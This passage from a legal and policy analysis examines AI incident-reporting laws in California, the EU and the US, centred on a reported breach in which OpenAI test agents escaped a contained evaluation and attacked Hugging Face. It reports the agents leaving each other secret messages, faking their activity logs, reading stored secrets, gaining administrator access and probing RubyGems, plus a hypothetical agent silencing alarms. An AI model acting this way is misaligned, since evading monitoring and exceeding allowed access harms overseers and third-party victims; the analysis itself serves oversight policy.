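Evidence that the breach involved deception has emerged since July. At that time, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the AI evaluation organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring, but this finding came out more than two weeks after Snow testified.

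SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The exclusion doesn't extend to every incident during an evaluation, although Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents outside one. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

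The remaining condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider that a breach with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of the mass casualties or damage that the law is meant to address. However, the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's agents had carried one out. The officials' conclusion is therefore easy to defend for three of the four kinds of incident, but debatable for deception.

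The Office of Emergency Services does not seem to have changed its position. Mission Local reported in September that the office had told it the law isn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but most such incidents don't involve a company's own models escaping and attacking someone else.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. A similar breach in 2027 would raise the same doubts there, although a developer that did have to report it would have less time to do so.

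Arnold and Llerena also object that under these laws, someone must work out whether the model was deceptive and whether the event shows a higher risk before a developer has to report. This often takes information that the public and the government don't have and that incident reporting is meant to provide.

Some of the law's supporters were unhappy too. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

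### California's lawsuit

California has since pursued OpenAI under more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks SB 53.

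Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, the state learned of many of these incidents through an investigation prompted by a breach that Hugging Face had made public. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

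### Did OpenAI have to notify the EU?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models in the EU's top tier to report serious incidents, but it isn't obvious that this breach counted as one, or that the Act applied to models in a test.

Nobody died and the agents did not disrupt critical infrastructure, but the Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its infrastructure. The agents had broken into OpenAI's systems as well as Hugging Face's. Constantin reports that they read 956 stored secrets there and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They also accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. If these contained personal data, the breach might also count as an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

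The dispute over testing is harder to resolve. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The European think tank cep concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules, partly because of the exemption and partly because, in its view, the duty in Article 55 is tied to market access. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that their developers never release.

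In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published by Lawfare in October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take a position between these two, arguing that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The reason could be the mix of models involved. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears to have been on the market already. Others ran on a more capable prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The exemption for models not yet on the market would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, but it might cover the prototype, which did most of the work, according to Constantin. If only a prototype escaped in a future incident, its developer would have a better argument for not reporting it.

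This would be a strange result, because the developer would have to report the less capable model but not the more capable one. The exemption makes sense when an experiment affects only the company running it, but this one affected Hugging Face, which had no part in it. On the other hand, the exception for real-world testing seems aimed at companies that choose to test outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a contained test. A court could reasonably decide either way.

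OpenAI's decision to notify doesn't settle the question, because it may have done so as a precaution. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

### RubyGems and the requests for information

OpenAI handled an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, differently. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

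OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit any vulnerability. On that account, there was probably no serious incident to report. If the researchers are right that the agents did try, the attempt looks like a near miss, which the AI Act doesn't generally require a provider to report on its own. Euractiv's headline suggests that OpenAI broke EU rules, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the company had not filed a report.

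OpenAI also didn't report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly. This is plausible, since OpenAI reported only the Hugging Face breach, the most serious of the three known incidents. By interpreting the term, the developer also decides which events the regulator hears about. The people who ran the RubyGems registry and the German website had no duty under the AI Act to tell the AI Office what they had seen.

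The AI Office can request information from companies without waiting for reports. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Anthropic's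 case concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

An information request can produce much more detail than an initial incident report, but the AI Office needs a reason to ask about a particular event. It could ask about RubyGems because independent researchers had published their findings.

### Is Hugging Face a developer of advanced AI?

Hosting other companies' models, even frontier models, doesn't make Hugging Face a developer under the EU's rules or the three state laws.

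Hugging Face could still qualify because of a model it had trained itself, but the model would have to be very large. Suppose that it trained one with 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3×10^9) × (1.1×10^13) ≈ 2×10^23 operations.

This much compute is enough for the model to count as general-purpose under the European Commission's rough test. But it is a fiftieth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a five-hundredth of the threshold at which California's duties begin, so the model would not normally create a duty to report incidents in either place.

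Hugging Face signed the Paris Call in November, but the Call and the G7's code are both voluntary, so neither creates a legal duty to report incidents.

Hugging Face was also a deployer under the EU AI Act, because it used AI to respond to the attack. It first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. This use is unlikely to count as high-risk. More importantly, a deployer's duty under the Act concerns incidents involving the system it uses, and GLM-5.2 didn't cause this incident.

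### What Hugging Face owed as the victim

No AI law seems to have required Hugging Face to report the breach, because it was neither the developer nor the deployer of the agents that attacked it. Legally, it was more like the tenant in the boiler example than the landlord, although it had a security team and more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse.

Hugging Face could have filed a voluntary report through California's public channel, but on 16 July it would have had the same trouble with the form as the landlord, because it didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI could identify the model, but the state did not require it to report.

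Data-protection law is more likely to have applied. HSF Kramer explains in a note that an attack without a human attacker can still be a personal data breach under EU and UK law. The company that controls the data normally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the five datasets held personal data that Hugging Face's customers controlled, Hugging Face would have had to tell those customers, who might then have had to notify the regulator. If the datasets held only public code or test questions, there may have been nothing to report, unless the stolen credentials or other records identified people.

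This duty falls mainly on whoever held the data, even if another company's agents took it. The regulator would want to know what data the agents accessed and who might be harmed. It would not necessarily learn which model was responsible, and Hugging Face could not have told the regulator that on 16 July.

Network security rules might also have applied. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many cloud computing providers to report significant incidents, and Hugging Face's hosting business might count as such a provider, depending on its size and where it is established. The closest federal law in the United States is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. In August, Goryachev noted on a personal site that the government was still finalizing the rules to implement it. Those rules would require operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours,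 but they were designed for businesses such as pipelines and hospitals and probably wouldn't cover a model-hosting platform.

AI law therefore does not seem to have required Hugging Face to report the breach to the police or to disclose it publicly. If the company had not disclosed it, the public might have heard of the breach much later or not at all.

### GovAI's proposals

The research organization GovAI published a policy brief on these gaps, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, on 18 September. The brief notes that the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached. Most of its seven recommendations would change OpenAI's duties far more than Hugging Face's.

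GovAI proposes that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. If California adopted both proposals, a developer could no longer avoid reporting an incident on the grounds that nobody was hurt. In the EU, the second proposal would remove the doubt about prototypes. The RubyGems incident might also become reportable, if the agents did try to exploit a vulnerability. But widening the range of reportable events doesn't by itself extend the duty to anyone new, so Hugging Face would still not have to report if the duty stayed with developers.

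Independent investigations would come closest to affecting a victim. GovAI wants them to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reports that it covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been. A compulsory investigation could go further, and would probably need the victim's logs as well as the developer's. Legislators would have to decide whether the victim must hand them over. Even then, the victim would only have to respond to an investigation that had already begun, which is a lighter duty than reporting the incident.

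GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Without that protection, companies could be discouraged from reporting. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, and OpenAI is now being sued partly over the gap between what it told investigators and what it told the public. But that gap is also a reason to limit any protection to companies that report promptly and fully. A safe harbour that covered victims could make them more willing to share evidence, especially if they feared revealing their own security failures, but it wouldn't oblige them to report anything.

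The other recommendations would mostly help victims. More reliable ways of tracing an agent to its source might have spared Hugging Face five days of not knowing who had attacked it. GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data and fix the failures that investigators find, and it wants the lessons shared across the industry. Arnold and Llerena would let governments pass warnings to vulnerable companies where appropriate. Such warnings could help the next target, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to warn the companies their agents have broken into.

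## US federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to report incidents. Three bills would increase federal oversight of the most capable AI, and two of them include a reporting duty. None appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. The Trump administration has relied on a voluntary accord, a task force and guidance.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California uses. The bill focuses more on testing than on reporting. Before releasing an advanced system, developers would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and give the department information on request.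 The bill sets no deadline for reporting incidents and would place no duties on companies that only use such systems.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is much closer to the state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. They introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. In early September it was still pending in one of them, the Energy and Commerce Committee.

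The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. It then sorts frontier developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI:

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
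| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; register; have a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate |

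A developer in any tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it in the table. To reach a higher tier, a developer and its affiliates must together meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. Spending includes money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI.

These tests can give very different results from California's single test of $500 million in annual revenue. A lab that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1.5 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill but not in California. A supermarket group with $20 billion in annual sales that spent $400 million training a frontier model would be a large developer in California but in the lowest federal tier. A lab with no product to sell would also be in the lowest tier, even if it had spent $5 billion.

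As in California, every frontier developer would have to report incidents, whatever its revenue. The federal penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, would apply to all of them, whereas California can fine only large frontier developers.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. This limit is odd because the bill also requires the thresholds to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 5×10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the definition to cover those models.

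### Incidents in which nobody is hurt

California requires a report about stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would drop this condition, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if the intruder did nothing with them. The bill keeps California's other two kinds of incident, which are harm from a catastrophic risk and certain deception of the developer.

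Under this definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach if the models involved were above the compute threshold. The agents left their test environment and attacked another company, which looks like a clear loss of control. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, and OpenAI might have had to report many of those too.

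However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and without the injury condition, the duty to report depends more on what the term means. An agent that ignores one order to stop and obeys the next has arguably been out of control for a few seconds. A developer with millions of customers could see this every day, and it isn't clear whether Congress would want a report each time. In the boiler example, the developer might have to report the silenced alarms even if a caretaker had restarted the heating before the tenant fell ill.

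The developer would have 72 hours to report, starting when it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. This matches New York and Illinois. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could then sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

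### Customers, modifiers and hosts

The FRONTIER Act would not require a company that only uses AI to report anything. Within 180 days after the bill becomes law, the Under Secretary would have to open a confidential channel for reports from frontier developers and the public. As in California, the government could choose whether to review the public's reports. The landlord would also have the same difficulty explaining why the event qualified.

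Under the bill, a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might have to report incidents to the federal government, and it could be fined if it didn't. The bill's definition of a frontier developer resembles the one in Illinois, which omits California's words about the person's own compute and so makes it easier to count the original training run. The bill might therefore cover a start-up that added 10^23 operations to a model trained with 3×10^26.

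Separately from its reporting duty, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order said otherwise, it would apply to versions that anyone, including other companies, had made by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another. It would also cover later models trained largely on the model's outputs, although the reporting duty has no such rule for these distilled models.

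An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them in the forbidden activity. A cloud company that knowingly kept serving a suspended model for its developer could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation. An order could cover an independent modifier's model without clearly binding the modifier.

### What states could still require

The bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause targets. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, developers would probably report to the Under Secretary instead of the three states.

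States could still regulate companies that deploy or use AI. The bill preserves state rules on "deployers or users", as long as those rules don't impose obligations on developers concerning how they develop, train, evaluate or release models. It also excludes a company that is "solely a deployer" from its definition of an AI developer. The bill doesn't define "deployer", but elsewhere it uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party, so "deployer" might describe a reseller better than a landlord. The landlord would be a user in either case, so a state could require landlords to report accidents caused by AI.

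States could not require developers of smaller models to report incidents. The federal reporting duty would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban on state reporting rules covers incidents involving "an AI model", with no compute threshold. A company that trained a model with 5×10^25 operations would owe the federal government no reports, and no state could require them. The ban could also shield many companies that modify models from state reporting rules, since the bill counts anyone who builds, trains or owns a model as an AI developer.

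The bill would leave in place state laws that apply to businesses generally. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so the bill would probably not have prevented it.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill takes a different approach to deciding which models are covered and who is responsible for a modified model.

The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It contains no compute threshold. Until the Secretary set the thresholds, no company could know for certain whether the law covered it.

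A developer of a covered model would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of the following had occurred:

- The model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems.
- Someone stole the model's weights, or made an attempt with a credible chance of success, or the model itself tried to copy them out without permission.
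- The model showed that it could materially help with dangerous cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- The model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research, and the developer believed that this could have serious implications for security or safety.
- One of these things nearly happened and would have posed a serious risk, but luck or an outsider prevented it.

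The Secretary could add to the list, and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Developers could send incomplete reports and supplement them later. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

Several of these triggers are abilities rather than events, so a developer might have to report a test result even if nothing had gone wrong. The Secretary would also have to give particular weight to the same abilities when deciding which models to cover, so developers might have to report some models as soon as the law covered them.

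The near-miss rule applies only if the developer's own safeguards played no part in preventing the harm. A developer would have to report a near miss if the attacker gave up, but not if its filter blocked the dangerous request. A caretaker who restarted the boiler would be the kind of outsider the rule describes, but one cold building is unlikely to be a serious risk to public safety.

The bill excludes behaviour during a test only if the test was designed to elicit that behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI would have had trouble using this exclusion for the Hugging Face breach, because at least one of the models involved appears to have been on the market.

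A company that substantially modifies a covered model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes a covered developer if the Secretary determines that the change "causes the model to meet a threshold". A start-up that trained a covered model to find software vulnerabilities might fall under this rule, but one that trained it to answer plumbing questions probably would not. The wording is slightly circular, since a covered model has presumably met a threshold before anyone modifies it. The sensible reading is that the change must give the model a new dangerous ability, but the Secretary's regulations would have to make this clear.

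Companies outside the definition would have no duty to report, and the bill doesn't create a channel for them to report voluntarily. The Secretary could use subpoenas to check whether developers had complied. It is unclear whether the subpoenas could cover a customer's logs, because the subpoena clause refers both to "any person" and to persons subject to the law.

Moran's bill would protect developers in return for reporting. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or penalize the developer, except for breaking the reporting law. A state could still sue over the underlying incident if it obtained its evidence independently. This resembles the safe harbours that GovAI wants to pilot, but the protection would not depend on how promptly or candidly the developer reported. The bill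 doesn't preempt state reporting laws, so a developer might have to report the same event to both the federal government and California.

### The accord and the task force

The administration has so far chosen agreements over legislation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* on 29 September that Vice President JD Vance had praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six develop AI models rather than only using them.

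The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Auditors might discover incidents that a company had not disclosed, but auditing a company's controls is different from notifying the government of each failure.

Hiscott and Hendrycks note that "Super Intelligence" in the accord refers to AI in general, not only to AI that surpasses humans. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an executive order, also signed on 29 September, that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with the new one. Because an agency can now call even a simple spam filter "SI", the label does not help a company work out whether its AI is advanced, and it does not give the owner of a spam filter any new duties.

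Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and critical infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026).

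The task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Labs have good reasons to take this seriously, since the government is an important customer and could support stricter laws. But the demand does not seem to be based on any federal AI statute, so it is better understood as political pressure than as a legal duty. It is also addressed to labs, not to their customers.

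### The October guidance on "control incidents"

In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance that briefly mentions customers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as the government's most detailed on securing the closed environments where developers test models.

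NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is primarily for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks that people supervise only lightly. The practices could also be relevant to "deployers of such SI agents", meaning companies that operate them. The agencies set no compute threshold or test score for "highly capable", so a landlord using an agent to control heating would have to judge whether it qualified.

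*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) explains that all ten practices are voluntary and run from preparation to reporting. The three on reporting are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. An organization that followed all three would go well beyond what California requires, because SB 53 doesn't make developers warn companies harmed by their agents.

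The agencies built the guidance around a new term, the "SI control incident", which is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The limits can be implicit, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the organization. It can happen during the agent's development, evaluation or use. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

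The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition, because OpenAI had instructed its agents to hack within a closed test, not to break into a real company. The boiler case fits in part. The agencies give unauthorized manipulation of physical equipment as an example, and the agent silenced alarms that let people supervise it. Turning off the boiler is a more doubtful fit, because the landlord had told the agent to save fuel and had given it an outdated list. Whether anyone went to hospital does not affect whether either case meets the definition.

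The agencies' meaning of "uninstructed" excludes some serious events. If a criminal hid commands in an email and the heating agent obeyed them, the agencies would treat its actions as instructed and would not regard them as the main cause of a control incident. The landlord would have suffered a cyberattack instead. The agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or its information. In July, OpenAI therefore had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident, although both involved the same agents.

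This division helps explain why *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece, calls victims "dangerously exposed". Under the guidance, organizations should coordinate with affected parties and set up channels to receive outsiders' reports of control incidents. But these steps depend on the company whose agent caused the incident, and Hugging Face did not know which company that was for five days.

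The agencies also leave each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, so a developer and a customer could disagree about whether the same event was serious enough to report. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks.

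## Duties that come from the sector, not the model

US agencies are still working out what companies that use AI should report, but some industries have had reporting rules for years. A bus contractor, a hospital or a cryptocurrency exchange may have to report an AI failure even if it has never trained a model. Whether these rules apply depends on the company's business and the kind of harm. Few of them mention AI, and none depends on training compute.

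### The operator of a driverless vehicle

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts for three years from the date of issue. NHTSA still treated it as the version in force in a 2026 filing to continue collecting the reports.

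The order applies to manufacturers of vehicles and driving systems, and to "operators", meaning anyone who runs a vehicle with an automated driving system on a public road. This definition is much narrower than the EU AI Act's. An automated driving system can do all of the driving at least some of the time (levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale). At level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. Only manufacturers must report level 2 crashes, so a courier firm whose vans have level 2 assistance has no duty under the order.

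NHTSA doesn't need a definition of "advanced" AI because it names the companies that must report. The order binds a company only after the agency has served it with a copy, so a taxi firm that had just bought its first driverless cars would have no duty to report under the order until it was served. The recipients are mostly carmakers, software firms and parts suppliers, but they also include MV Transportation, a contractor that runs bus services.

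An operator must report a crash if the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The deadline depends on the result:

| Result of the crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle towed away | Five calendar days after the operator has notice |
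| Other property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| Other property damage of $1,000 or less, if the driverless vehicle hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month |

"Notice" includes complaints, lawsuits and media reports, even if the operator hasn't verified them. An operator therefore can't delay its report by investigating first, as a developer in California might. A driverless vehicle can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it allegedly braked so suddenly that the car behind swerved into a wall.

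Suppose a bus contractor runs a driverless shuttle whose driving system another company built. On Friday 6 November 2026, the shuttle knocks over a cyclist, who is unhurt. The contractor learns of the crash the same day and must report it to NHTSA by Wednesday 11 November. That is a federal holiday, but NHTSA extends only monthly deadlines for weekends and holidays. If the shuttle had instead scraped a parked car and caused $400 of damage, the report would be due by 15 December.

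If the company that built the driving system has already reported the crash, the contractor doesn't have to file its own report unless it has materially different information. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a deployer and a provider will both have to notify the authority about the same incident.

A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA intends to make most of each report public. A company can request confidentiality only for the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. By contrast, California exempts reports under its frontier law from public-records requests.

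Under the 2025 amendments, manufacturers no longer have to report a level 2 crash merely because the car needed towing, as Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* explains. Consumer Reports objected that the government should have strengthened the programme instead. Operators of driverless vehicles still have to report crashes that end with a tow.

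### A hospital that uses an AI medical device

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The tool marks a scan as normal, a doctor relies on that result, and the patient dies. The hospital did not build the tool, but it must report the death under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) medical device rules (Title 21, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations).

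These rules call a hospital a "device user facility". The term also covers nursing homes, outpatient surgical centres, and outpatient diagnostic and treatment centres, but not physicians' offices. Congress created the duty in 1990, long before AI tools were common in hospitals, because the FDA was hearing about too few device failures from manufacturers alone.

| Event | Whom the hospital must tell | Deadline |
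|---|---|---|
| Death of a patient | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Serious injury to a patient | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Malfunction that hurt nobody | Nobody, though the hospital may report voluntarily | None |

The period starts when the hospital's medical staff become aware of information that reasonably suggests the device caused or contributed to the harm, or may have. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent it. A hospital that filed any reports during the year must also send the FDA a summary by 1 January.

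The hospital doesn't need to show that the device was broken, because user error and poor labelling also count as ways a device can contribute to harm. AI tools make some mistakes even when they work as specified. A tool that detects 95% of bleeds misses one in twenty, and such a miss could contribute to a death and require a report. Staff might not file one, though, if they attribute the miss to the tool's known error rate or to the doctor.

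After a serious injury, the hospital tells the manufacturer, which normally has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA. The FDA might therefore first hear of the injury about six weeks after the hospital noticed it. The manufacturer's deadline is five work days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. So if a second doctor catches the missed bleed in time, the manufacturer might still have to report the near miss. But the hospital doesn't have to tell the manufacturer, so the near miss may go unreported.

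The hospital's duty depends on whether the software is legally a medical device. Software that analyses medical images usually is. Congress has excluded administrative software and some software that gives clinicians recommendations they can check for themselves. If a hospital uses a general chatbot to summarize patients' notes and the summary leaves out an allergy, the FDA's rules might not require a report even if the patient dies. Some states require hospitals to report serious medical errors whether or not a device was involved.

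Hospitals get some protection in return. Private litigants generally can't use a hospital's report as evidence in a civil suit unless the person who made it knew it contained false information. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give AI developers similar protection, but the FDA's rule already protects companies that only use the technology.

### The Binance theft

An AI tool can also do harm when an attacker takes it over. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its internal AI tools to help reach its wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the incident report that Binance published on 3 November.

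The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned whom the engineer worked with. In September, they used a fake job offer to get a colleague to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used the colleague's computer and the AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers, and within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one currency.

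The FBI blamed a North Korean group, though North Korea denied it. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* cites a security expert's view that Binance's own tools became part of the attack. Binance may have built the tools on another company's model, but building or using such tools would not make it a frontier developer.

An event like this can trigger duties under several laws on data, networks and finance:

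| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Company that controls the personal data | Data-protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours after becoming aware; affected people without undue delay | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| NIS2 directive, EU | Mostly medium-sized and large organizations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and cloud computing | National cybersecurity team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Significant incident |
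| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Financial companies, including authorized crypto firms | Financial supervisor | Four hours after classifying the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; further reports later | Major incident involving information technology |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), US, not yet in effect | Covered operators of critical infrastructure | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 72 hours after reasonably believing that the incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Qualifying cyber incident or ransom payment |
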